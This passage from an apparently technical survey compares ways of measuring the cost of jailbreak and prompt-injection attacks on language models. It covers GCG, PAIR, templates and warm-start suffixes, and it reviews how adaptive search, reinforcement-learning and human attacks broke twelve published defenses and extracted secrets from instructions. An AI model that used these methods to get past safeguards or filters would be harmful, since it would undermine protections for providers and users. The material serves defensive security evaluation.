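where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens. The factor of 2 is there because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Computing gradients requires a backward pass, which costs about twice as much as a forward pass.

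An attempt with a handwritten template costs one response from the target and one verdict from the judge. PAIR adds a call to the helper model that rewrites the request. A GCG step costs far more, because it runs the target on every candidate:

$$c_{\text{GCG}} = (128+3)\cdot 2N_M L_{\text{opt}} + 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J$$

N_M and N_J are the sizes of the target and the judge. L_opt is the length of the request with its suffix, L_gen is the length of the response, and L_J is the length of the judge's input. Ehghaghi and colleagues use 128 candidates per step and count the gradient as three forward passes, which includes an allowance for GCG's handling of tokens.

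For a target with 7 billion parameters and a prompt of 100 tokens, one forward pass takes 1.4 TFLOPs (trillion FLOPs), so the candidates and the gradient take about 183. Generating a response of 250 tokens adds 3.5, and processing 2,000 tokens with a judge of 8 billion parameters adds 32. The whole step takes about 219 TFLOPs, as much as six attempts with a template.

The risk-compute curve plots the share of requests broken within λ steps against the average computation spent per request up to that point:

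$$\bar{C}(\lambda) = \sum_{t=1}^{\lambda} c(t)\,\bigl(1-R(t-1)\bigr), \qquad R(0) = 0$$

where c(t) is the cost of step t and R(t − 1) the share of requests broken before that step. A request adds no further cost once it is broken. The main summary figure is the compute to 50% risk, the average spending per request at which the attack has broken half of the requests. Because this average also covers the requests that are still unbroken, the attacker has spent about twice as much per success.

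Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three attacks on 200 HarmBench requests, each with ten random seeds and at most ten steps. The template attack picks at random from eight published ways of disguising a request. The table gives the compute to 50% risk in TFLOPs, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
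| Qwen2.5-3B | 174 (81%) | 34 (97%) | 13 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |
| Tulu3-8B, imitation training | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| Tulu3-8B, plus preference training | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| Tulu3-8B, plus reinforcement learning | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

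The attack cost rises twentyfold from the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model for GCG, but less than threefold for templates. An evaluator who tested only with GCG might conclude that a larger model is much safer, even though it is only a little harder to attack with a list of templates.

Tulu 3 is an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The copy trained only to imitate example answers resisted all three attacks best, and the two later stages reduced the FLOPs needed for an attack. The success rates alone show the same pattern, so the FLOP counts add little here.

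Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with additional safety training by reinforcement learning. The training made PAIR and the templates somewhat more resource-intensive, but GCG's success rate on JailbreakBench rose from 28% to 63%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used adversarial prompts in natural language, whereas GCG finds token sequences unlike anything in that training. That would explain why the training didn't protect the model against GCG, but not why it made the model more vulnerable to it.

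With little compute, PAIR succeeds more often on the safety-trained model than on the original, but with more compute the order of these two models reverses. A success rate at a single budget can't show this. The averages also hide large differences between kinds of request. With templates, reaching 50% risk on the safety-trained model took about five times as much compute for harassment as for cybercrime.

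### What the FLOP figures can support

The ten-step limit is the most serious weakness. Ehghaghi and colleagues record the cost as infinite if an attack doesn't break half of the requests in ten steps. This means only that ten steps were not enough, and the original GCG runs for 500. Each step replaces one token, so after ten steps at least half of the 20-token suffix is still the initial exclamation marks. The GCG column therefore mostly shows how quickly the attack makes early progress from a cold start. By the same rule, Llama-2 would have had an infinite cost in LeVi and colleagues' cold searches, yet their best warm start succeeded on half of the requests within two steps, according to the keyword judge.

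Model size by itself also increases the computation an attack needs. Excluding the judge, a GCG step on a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 times the computation of a step on a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Much of the twentyfold rise in FLOPs would therefore have appeared even if both attacks had taken the same number of steps. The larger model was harder to attack, since GCG's success rate fell from 99% to 73%, but the rise in FLOPs overstates how much harder.

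When an attack needs little computation, the judge accounts for more of the total than the attack does. With the lengths given in the paper, judging a response from the 0.5B model takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as generating it. An attacker who reads the responses instead of using the judge would avoid nearly all of that. The absolute figures are also doubtful. By the paper's own formula, a single verdict should take at least 29 TFLOPs, but the reported total for the whole template attack on the smallest model is 8 TFLOPs. The totals are better read as rough comparisons between attacks than as the amount of computation an attacker would use.

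*Risk Under Pressure* also includes a transfer test with Qwen3-8B as the target. The success rate of GCG suffixes found on a surrogate model rose quickly and then leveled off at 15% (6% on JailbreakBench). The surrogate is Tulu3-8B after preference training in the paper's description of the method, but Qwen2.5-0.5B in its results. Qwen2.5-0.5B is almost certainly right, because the transferred attack gained about five times as much risk per TFLOP as GCG did directly on Tulu3-8B. That would make no sense if the transferred suffixes had taken as much compute to find, since they succeeded less often.

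Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude from the plateau that the quality of the suffixes and the robustness of the target set the limit, and that more computation would not help. But they ran ten steps on a very weak surrogate, which isn't enough to establish this. The surrogate complies with 99% of requests within those ten steps, and if each search stops once the surrogate complies, the later steps hardly improve the suffixes. A longer search or a stronger surrogate might raise the limit.

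A FLOP count also leaves out the work of the people who wrote the templates. The template attack's count is low because its eight disguises already existed. It benefits from earlier work much as a warm start does, except that people did the searching.

### The case for target calls

For attacks that only send text and read responses, He and colleagues prefer to count calls to the target model. Every such attack has to call the target, while only some use a helper model or gradients. Outsiders can count calls even on a closed model, where they can't calculate FLOPs because they don't know the model's size. Calls are also limited, because providers set quotas and may warn, restrict or ban an account that keeps sending harmful requests. Two attacks that use equal computation can differ greatly in how much they expose the attacker to these limits.

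An attack that makes few calls to the target can still make many calls to the attacker's helper model. In He and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B on the JailbreakBench requests, ReNeLLM exceeds a 60% success rate with a limit of one target call per request, but it averages 17.5 helper calls to prepare that one prompt. PAIR needs a limit of 13 target calls and averages 7.1 helper calls. For a 90% success rate, ReNeLLM needs a limit of four target calls and averages 30.3 helper calls, while Rainbow Teaming needs a limit of 82 and averages 20.0. The target-call figures are limits and the helper-call figures are averages, so they can't be added together.

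ReNeLLM makes so many helper calls because a filter checks whether each rewritten request still looks harmful and, if not, sends it back for another rewrite. ReCode, an attack by He and colleagues, drops this filter and makes one helper call for each target call. With at most 20 target calls on GPT-5, ReCode succeeded on 85% of requests with an average of 7.2 helper calls, while ReNeLLM succeeded on 31% with an average of 26.0. An attack that needs few target calls therefore does not have to make many helper calls.

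Target calls also differ in how much attention they attract. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, ReCode made 1,580 target calls for 100 requests, and the interface marked 40.4% of those calls as filtered. A variant that did not wrap the request in code made 1,198 calls, of which 15.1% were filtered, and succeeded more often (57% versus 46%). The number of filtered calls may be a better guide than the total to an attacker's risk of being noticed and banned.

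He and colleagues acknowledge that their count omits tokens, prices and the work of writing templates. It also omits preparation on other models, so a suffix that took hours to find on a surrogate would count as only one target call. This count is correct for a provider that wants to know how many suspicious messages it will see, but it understates the effort behind the attack. When attackers run an open model on their own hardware, there is little reason to count target calls, because nobody enforces a quota or watches the requests.

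### Cost per success

Some researchers combine success and effort in one number. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, present a defense that makes a model reason about the whole conversation before each answer. To measure how much harder it makes an attack, they divide the average effort per request by the success rate:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{\bar{b}}{\mathrm{ASR}}$$

The effort per successful attack is the total effort, including failed searches, divided by the number of successes. Dividing the defended model's figure by the undefended model's gives the relative effort needed to attack the defended model.

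A measure of an attack's effort has to account for failures. For example, on Llama-3.1-8B, the AutoDAN-Turbo attack succeeded on 90.8% of requests within ten attempts and used an average of 3.5 attempts per request. With the TRACE defense, it succeeded on 38.3% and used an average of 8.0. The average attempts per request rose by a factor of 2.3, but the attempts per success rose from 3.9 to 20.9, a factor of 5.4.

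Miah and colleagues report increases in cost per success of between 3.1 and 122 times for seven multi-turn attacks. The highest figure is for ICON, which places the harmful request in an authoritative-looking context. ICON succeeded on two of 120 requests (1.7%). The 95% interval for that rate is about 0.5% to 5.9%, so with the same average effort the increase could be from about 35 to more than 400 times. If neither request had succeeded, the cost per success would have been undefined.

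Most of the increase in effort per success reflects the lower success rate. ICON's success rate fell by a factor of 52, while its average effort per request rose by a factor of only 2.3. Across the seven attacks, average effort per request rose by factors of about 1.0 to 2.5. The increase for each attack is meaningful, but the underlying effort can't be compared between attacks because Miah and colleagues count turns for some and whole attempts, search iterations or reformulations for others.

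The number of steps per success also depends on when the attacker gives up. Suppose an attack succeeds on half of 100 requests after ten steps and never succeeds on the rest. With a limit of 100 steps per request, the attack uses 5,500 steps for 50 successes, or 110 each. With a limit of 1,000, it uses 50,500 steps, or 1,010 each. The higher limit makes the model look about nine times as hard to break, even though the model and the attack are the same.

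Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, keep the success rate but give late successes less credit. They argue that each further call to the target gives the provider another chance to notice the attack and intervene. The score for request i is

$$Z_i = \max\left\{0,\ S_i - c\left(\frac{K_i}{N}\right)^2\right\}$$

where S_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, K_i is the number of calls after the first, N is the maximum, and c is the size of the penalty. The step-discounted success rate is the average of these scores. With c = 0.2, the value Menon and Cheng use, even the slowest success keeps 80% of its credit. An attack that always succeeds on its last call and breaks 60% of requests scores 48%, slightly more than one that breaks 47% on its first call. Failures score zero however long they take, so the effort spent on them disappears.

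The discount also depends on the limit. A success on the 20th call loses 18% of its credit if the limit is 20 calls, but only 0.1% if the limit is 250. A tester could therefore raise the score by allowing more calls, even if the attack used none of the extra calls.

Menon and Cheng gave GCG 250 steps and PAIR 20. The discount lowered GCG's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 54.0% to 45.3%, and PAIR's rate on Zephyr-7B from 60% to 48%. On all three models, PAIR's discounted rate is exactly 80% of the original, so every success received the full penalty, no matter when it occurred. GCG also ran for its whole budget, but they counted its steps only up to the one with the lowest loss. They attribute PAIR's larger discount to a higher cost per iteration, but the different counting rules are enough to explain it.

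The reason given for the penalty also fits PAIR better than GCG. A GCG attacker runs the search on a private copy of the model, where no provider can detect it. The score also counts each GCG step as one call, leaving out the many candidates that the step runs through a model.

### What a warm start costs

Attacks that reuse earlier results also raise the question of how to count precomputation, the work of preparing those results. The experiments with CRI, which picks the most promising of several earlier suffixes for each new request, provide enough data to estimate it. On Llama-2, the version with 25 suffixes (25-CRI) succeeded on all 50 test requests, with a median of two steps. Preparing the suffixes took up to 25 × 500 = 12,500 steps.

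In the tests by LeVi and colleagues, the cold start from punctuation averaged 212 steps over the half of the requests on which it succeeded. If each failure used all 500 steps, the average over all requests is

$$0.5 \times 212 + 0.5 \times 500 = 356$$

The warm start has no failures, so its reported average of about 23 steps needs no correction. It saves about 333 steps per request, and the preparation pays for itself after

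$$n^{*} = \frac{12{,}500}{356-23} \approx 37.5$$

or 38 requests. The next table assumes that both success rates stay the same for any number of requests.

| Requests attacked | Total steps, cold | Total steps, warm | Steps per success, cold | Steps per success, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,561 | 12,726 | 712 | 1,273 |
| 19 | 6,766 | 12,930 | 712 | 681 |
| 38 | 13,531 | 13,360 | 712 | 352 |
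| 50 | 17,804 | 13,632 | 712 | 273 |
| 500 | 178,040 | 23,820 | 712 | 48 |

For the 50 requests in the test, the warm start takes about 273 steps per success. That is well below the cold start's 712, but far above the median of two. The warm start needs fewer steps per success than the cold start after 19 requests, because the cold start succeeds on half of its requests. Starting from a randomly chosen earlier suffix, which requires the same preparation, takes about 603 steps per success over 50 requests. Most of the reduction therefore depends on choosing the suffix well.

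LeVi and colleagues made their own estimate from the averages over successes. They measured about 0.0003 GPU-hours per step, which gives 3.75 GPU-hours for the preparation. For 500 requests, they calculated 7.15 GPU-hours with the warm start and 32 with the cold start. Counting failures raises the cold-start figure to about 53, so they understated their method's advantage. But they tested only 50 requests. With their averages, the warm start saves enough steps to make up for the preparation only after 66 requests, so the cold start would have used fewer steps in total on those 50.

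The benefit is much smaller on a model that is easy to attack. On Vicuna, where the cold start succeeds on 98% of requests, the same calculation gives an average of 94 steps for the cold start and 36 for the warm start. It would take 218 requests for the steps saved to equal the steps used in preparation. Over 50 requests, including preparation, the warm start would take 292 steps per success and the cold start 95.

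These estimates assume that every step takes the same amount of compute, which is reasonable because both searches test 16 candidates per step. They leave out the 25 model runs needed to choose a suffix, which add the equivalent of one or two steps per request. They also don't count the attack's successes on 11 preparation requests or include the work of choosing the settings.

Steps would be a poor unit for comparing 25-CRI with the versions that use fewer suffixes. LeVi and colleagues define the preparation cost as the number of steps summed over the suffixes, so one suffix for all 25 requests takes 500 steps instead of the 12,500 for 25 suffixes. But each of those 500 steps has to test the suffix on all 25 requests, so the total computation can be about the same.

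The preparation takes 12,500 steps, but each uses far fewer FLOPs than a step with GCG's original settings. If the gradient counts as three forward passes, a step with 16 candidates takes the equivalent of 19 passes, and a step with GCG's original 512 takes 515. The preparation therefore needs about as much computation as a single 500-step run with the original settings. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost $7.50, probably less than the time of the person who sets it up.

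The choice of judge affects the result more than any of these assumptions. GPT-4 accepted only about 20% of the responses from the best warm start. That leaves ten successes instead of the keyword judge's 50, and raises the average from 273 steps per success to about 1,360. An attacker who continued after each false success might need fewer steps, but the experiment stopped at the first response without a refusal phrase.

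Finally, the attacker may not have to do the preparation. Once someone publishes a set of working suffixes, others can use them to attack the same model in about 23 steps per request, or without any search if a suffix works unchanged. The 273-step figure applies to an attacker who starts from nothing and has 50 requests to attack.

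## Defenses re-tested with stronger attacks

Developers usually test a new defense by running other researchers' attacks at default settings. When such an attack fails, the defense may work, but the attack may also have had too little computation, started from a poor position, or been unsuited to the defense.

The vulnerability that a test misses is the gap between the m requests that the attack breaks and the v requests that some permitted input would break. If the same attack would break m* requests with unlimited computation and the best possible starting text, this gap has two parts:

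$$v - m = (v - m^{*}) + (m^{*} - m)$$

More computation or a better starting point can remove only the second part. The attacker has to change the attack to remove the first part, for instance by choosing another objective, learning how the defense works, or allowing inputs that the search had excluded.

More computation can partly make up for a poor start. If one random start in a thousand leads to success, the attacker needs about 700 starts for a 50% chance of success, while one well-chosen start might be enough. Checkpoint-GCG, which takes its starts from a defense's own training, gained far more from these starts than a cold search did from extra steps.

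### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers first encountered all three problems when testing image classifiers. The attacker changes an image slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. Evaluators report the classifier's accuracy under attack, so a high number favors the defense. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly shifts the pixels to increase the classifier's loss and pulls the image back whenever the change exceeds the allowed size.

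Other researchers undermined one defense's robustness claim mostly by running PGD for longer. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) introduced a defense that trains a classifier to give similar outputs for an image and its attacked version. Its developers reported 27.9% accuracy under attack on ImageNet. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) found that accuracy fell sharply when they raised the number of steps from the default 20 to 100, and was 0.6% with up to 1,000 steps. The developers replied that their figure came from other models, which they had not released, so the two numbers may not describe the same classifier.

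*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by attacking each model with several budgets. The table shows accuracy under attack for a released logit-pairing model, logit squeezing (a related method that needs less compute), and adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images.

| Defense and dataset | Few steps, one start | More steps, one start | More steps, many starts |
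|---|---|---|---|
| Logit pairing, Tiny ImageNet | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST digits | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training, MNIST digits | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

"Many" means 100 starts on Tiny ImageNet and 10,000 on MNIST. The second column also uses a larger step size, but the last two columns differ only in the number of starts. Restarts alone therefore cut the accuracy of logit squeezing from 39.0% to 5.0%. For some images, the attack worked only from a good starting point, and it took many random starts to find one. Adversarial training lost only about seven points under the same attack, so using many restarts does not break every defense.

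More steps would have achieved little against some other defenses, because their gradients gave the attack no useful direction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine learning conference and found that seven contained a component that made the gradient missing, random or useless. Athalye and colleagues replaced such components with smooth approximations when they computed the gradient, or averaged over the defense's randomness. They broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. Adversarial training did not have this flaw and kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

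Two years later, developers tested nearly all new defenses against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all 13 defenses they selected, with existing techniques. Many developers had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier defense without fitting it to their own. Some attacks also had an objective whose best solution was not a successful attack, so even a perfect search would have failed. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks.

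In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four different attacks that need no tuning. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers and found lower accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, about a quarter of the sample, the difference exceeded ten percentage points. The sample was broad, so these results also give an idea of how common overstated robustness was. AutoAttack used a similar amount of computation to the original tests, so the lower accuracies came mainly from better and more varied attacks.

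### Twelve defenses for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper appeared at USENIX Security in 2026.

Three of the defenses change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data, and RPO adds defensive text found by optimization. Circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate filters that look for malicious text. The remaining two defenses rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel gives a model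 a secret to repeat and checks whether the incoming text distracts the model from repeating it. MELON runs an agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack, choosing for each defense the ones they expected to work:

- The gradient attack was ordinary GCG, which they ran only against RPO.
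- In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model proposes an input, sees the response and a score, and tries again. It had 32 sessions of five rounds per sample, or 160 attempts, and its weights changed as it learned which proposals scored well. It also received the method section of the paper describing the defense.
- The search attack keeps a varied pool of earlier attempts and asks a language model to improve on them. It could send up to 800 queries to the defended system for each scenario.
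- For the human attack, more than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the prompt injection tests used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a test suite in which an agent handles email, messages or travel bookings and finds an injected instruction in its data. The "static" success rates below come from the suite's fixed injection template. The medians include only scenarios in which the search succeeded.

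| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini: static | GPT-5 Mini: search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 45 |
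| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The other defenses did no better. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, and the search reached 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded on every StruQ sample, on 100% of HarmBench requests with circuit breakers and on 98% with RPO. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model perform the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model would. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, which matters because automatic judges can be badly wrong. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) found in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* that automatic judges overstated success rates by up to 213% compared with human judges.

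The row without a defense may be the most informative, because the fixed template never succeeded on undefended GPT-5 Mini, while the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer who added any defense to this model and tested it with the template would have measured a 0% attack success rate and might have credited the defense. Testing the undefended model first would have shown that the template could not be used to measure a defense's effect on this model.

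Nasr and colleagues say that the prompting defenses gave the model no added protection. Most of their results fit this, but on GPT-5 Mini the search succeeded in only 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting, compared with 75% without it. With 80 scenarios, sampling error alone would rarely produce a difference this large. But they ran the search only once per scenario and report that runs vary a lot.

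### Was it computation or adaptation?

The result on Gemini depended little on large query budgets. Against Spotlighting, half of the successful searches needed at most 14 queries, so a limit of 14 would have given a success rate of about 50%, compared with 28% for the fixed template. Most searches leveled off after 100 to 200 queries. The budget mattered more on GPT-5 Mini, where a limit of 50 queries would have missed more than half of the successes against Spotlighting, MELON and three of the four filters. Nasr and colleagues believe several parallel searches would reach a high success rate on GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

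The results for Data Sentinel also depended on how much computation the attack used. The reinforcement learning attack scored poorly at first, found a few partial successes midway, and then improved quickly. An evaluator who stopped early would have concluded that the defense held. But the attacker had also read how the defense works and wasn't compared with one that hadn't, so we can't tell whether computation alone would have been enough.

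MELON provides the best evidence about knowledge of the defense. On Llama-3.3-70B, the fixed template succeeded in 23% of scenarios. The search reached 76% without information about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew the paper and the code, because it then found injections that make the agent behave differently in the two runs. The last 19 points can be put down to adaptation, since the model and the search method stayed the same. (The table's figures for MELON probably come from the informed attack too, since its rate for Llama is also 95%.)

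The first 53 points are harder to explain because moving from a template to a search increases the number of attempts and also lets the attacker learn from each response and use better wording. To separate these effects, an evaluator could send the same defended model 800 varied injections written in advance. If they succeeded as often as the search, the number of attempts would be the cause. Nasr and colleagues did not include this test, and the same ambiguity affects nearly all their comparisons with earlier results.

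For two defenses, the reason earlier attacks failed also depends on which remedy one considers. Ordinary GCG broke RPO in 96% of cases, so no specially designed algorithm was needed. Reinforcement learning broke StruQ with readable text, but GCG also broke nearly all StruQ samples once it had better starting points. The failure of a cold GCG search on StruQ could therefore be blamed on either its starting point or the choice of attack, because fixing either one is enough.

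In the 29 scenarios that both human contestants and the search attempted, at least one contestant always succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. Here too, some of the gap may come from the number of attempts rather than human ingenuity, since hundreds of people amount to hundreds of independent starts and the search had one. If each independent run of the search had a 69% chance of success in every scenario, four runs would succeed at least once in 99% of scenarios. The real improvement would be smaller because scenarios differ in difficulty. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

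Later studies separate the causes better. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon is both the strongest attacker and the most robust defender. The attacker succeeded 13% of the time with a limit of 150 queries and 34% with the maximum budget. Only the budget changed, so the 150-query test understated the vulnerability measured at the maximum budget by more than half. The attacker also benefited from a database of strategies that had worked on earlier examples, a form of warm start that reuses ideas instead of tokens.

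*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a design that could isolate the effect of adapting an attack to its target. It tests web agents with a fixed attack, attacks refined against each defense, and attacks refined against another agent and reused unchanged. The reused attacks were also optimized, so if they do much worse than attacks refined on the target, the difference must come largely from adaptation.

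### When the search looks in only one place

In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) tested whether the convention of placing GCG's tokens after the request hides weaknesses. They ran GCG on 100 AdvBench requests and five open models, once with the tokens after the request and once before it. They then tried each finished string in both positions and had GPT-4 judge the responses.

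| Model | Optimized and tested after the request | Optimized and tested before the request | Optimized before, tested in both positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 11% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 60% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 94% | 71% | 80% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 35% | 36% |
| Vicuna-7B | 91% | 83% | 99% |

Neither prefixes nor suffixes are always better. On Qwen, prefixes had a success rate 15 points higher, which the usual suffix test would have missed, although the difference is barely statistically significant with 100 requests. Both searches used the same objective. A longer suffix search might have found more attacks, but it could not have found the prefixes because it was restricted to suffixes.

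Position had a larger effect when Eddoubi and colleagues reused strings on other models. Suffixes optimized on Llama-2 succeeded on 24% of requests on Vicuna in their original position, and on 73% when success in either position counted. The second figure allows two attempts instead of one, but that cannot explain the rise, because two independent attempts would succeed on only 42% of requests even if every request had the same 24% chance. But strings from the other models almost never worked on Llama-2 in either position.

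Researchers attacking image classifiers agreed on a limit to how far each pixel could change and searched within it. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that attacks on language models have no comparable limit, since any text might work. Every practical search therefore leaves out most of the inputs a real attacker could use, which was rarely a problem with image classifiers.

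### Are these attackers realistic?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computation because they want to find out whether each defense works, not how hard it is to break. They argue that a defense doesn't provide real security if a cluster of GPUs can overcome it in a day. Limbach and colleagues object that the attacks need "unrealistic amounts of compute". That may be true of reinforcement learning, which has to train an attacker model for each defense, but the attacks make a modest number of calls to the target model. The median successful search in the table above took between 13 and 110 queries, while Limbach and colleagues allow 512 responses per request in their own comparison. The compute needed to train an attacker is therefore not a reason to dismiss a result in which a defense fails after 14 messages.

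Some of the 12 defenses, such as StruQ and Data Sentinel, were research prototypes that no company relied on, and their failure is weak evidence about systems with several layers of protection. But Model Armor is a commercial product, and the search succeeded in 90% of scenarios when Model Armor protected Gemini 2.5 Pro. Recent commercial models have failed similar tests. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker got Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reveal every secret in their instructions, with the default safety settings on. This took no more than ten rounds for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

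The gap between weak and strong tests also varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best of several fixed attacks on each defense with the best of several adaptive ones. The average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen3-4B and by 11.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B. These gaps are much smaller than most of those that Nasr and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the best of several fixed attacks is a tougher baseline than a single template. The adaptive attacks may also have been weaker.

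A defense that fails against a determined attacker can still stop careless ones and demand more effort from the rest. Nasr and colleagues accept this for filters, which they call a useful but limited component. In one contest scenario, MELON cut the share of human submissions that fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode from 11.1% to 0.4%. Such shares are a rough guide because they depend on who took part and when. This may explain why the share on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard, since adding a filter is unlikely to make a model easier to fool. Filters can also hinder ordinary work. With PIGuard, the hardest filter to bypass, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary AgentDojo tasks, down from 74%.

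Rando and colleagues discuss the view that newer models are harder to attack and that layers of defense may make failures rare enough. They agree that average-case safety may be improving but see little progress in the worst case. They also warn that complex, secret systems are difficult for outsiders to test.

### Defenses that have held

Nasr and colleagues did not test "plan-then-execute" systems such as CaMeL, because the attack would necessarily have failed in most of their scenarios. In these systems, the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted data, so an injected instruction cannot add a new one. Their finding that all 12 defenses broke is therefore not evidence that every kind of defense would. This design protects only tasks that the agent can plan in advance, and an injection could still change the data that the agent uses. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band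 Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test for such systems in which the attacker knows the security policy, and describes it as an open question whether they would withstand a strong, optimized attack.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested nine configurations, and every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The exception was a simpler defense, a filter in ordinary program code that checks each response before the user sees it. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. If these had been independent attempts, a leak rate above about 0.02% would be unlikely for this attacker, although another attacker might do better. The approach works best when the developer knows exactly what must not get out, because a program can recognize a password far more easily than a harmful answer, which can take countless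 forms.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a combination of detectors based on unrelated signals is harder to evade than one improved detector, because an attack has to get past all of them at once. This is plausible, but Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks got past several filters in combination, so developers who combine detectors still have to show that their signals are independent enough.

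*MINE* (2026) tests its own defense, which removes suspicious passages from a document before a model answers questions about it, against an attacker who knows the algorithm and its settings. The attacker places two injections, worded to match the document's topic, at opposite ends of the text. The paper reports that its defense was the only usable one in the comparison. Reminding the model to ignore injections let 61% of these attacks through in one test. The attack is tailored to the defense, but it follows one design that the defense's developers chose in advance, and it does not revise the injection after each failure. Nasr and colleagues' search on MELON was tailored to the defense and also revised the injection after each failure, and knowledge of the defense accounted for the smaller part of its gain.

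## What a high attack cost does and does not establish

Security engineers estimate a system's work factor, the effort needed to break it, and compare it with a realistic attacker's resources. They rarely promise that nobody can break the system. Encryption depends on this reasoning. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, and an attacker who guesses has to try about half of them on average. At a trillion guesses per second, this would take about five billion billion years, so it doesn't matter that guessing would eventually work.

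Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the idea to jailbreaks, arguing that a weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it costs less than the attacker stands to gain. Making attacks more expensive could then protect a model, as could making them fail more often, and a developer would aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers rather than to make the model perfectly robust.

### The cheapest attack sets the price

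Let C(a, m) be the cost of getting a certain kind of harmful help from model m with attack a. An attacker who can choose both pays only

$$P = \min_{m}\ \min_{a}\ C(a, m)$$

The cost of a successful attack is an upper limit on the minimum attack cost, but a failed attack doesn't establish a lower limit. Ciphers have the same problem, since a new mathematical method can make an old key length useless. But a cipher is a fixed algorithm that experts can study for decades, while language models and their safeguards change within months.

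Safeguards can change after a model's release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models from ten developers respond to a fixed set of biology questions. Between early October and early November 2026, most scores stayed flat, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. An attack cost measured in October might therefore be out of date by November.

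The choice of model matters as much as the choice of attack. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight models in capability, and that even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions. If an open model can already give the help an attacker wants, a high attack cost on a closed model protects very little. It protects only the capabilities that less well-defended models lack.

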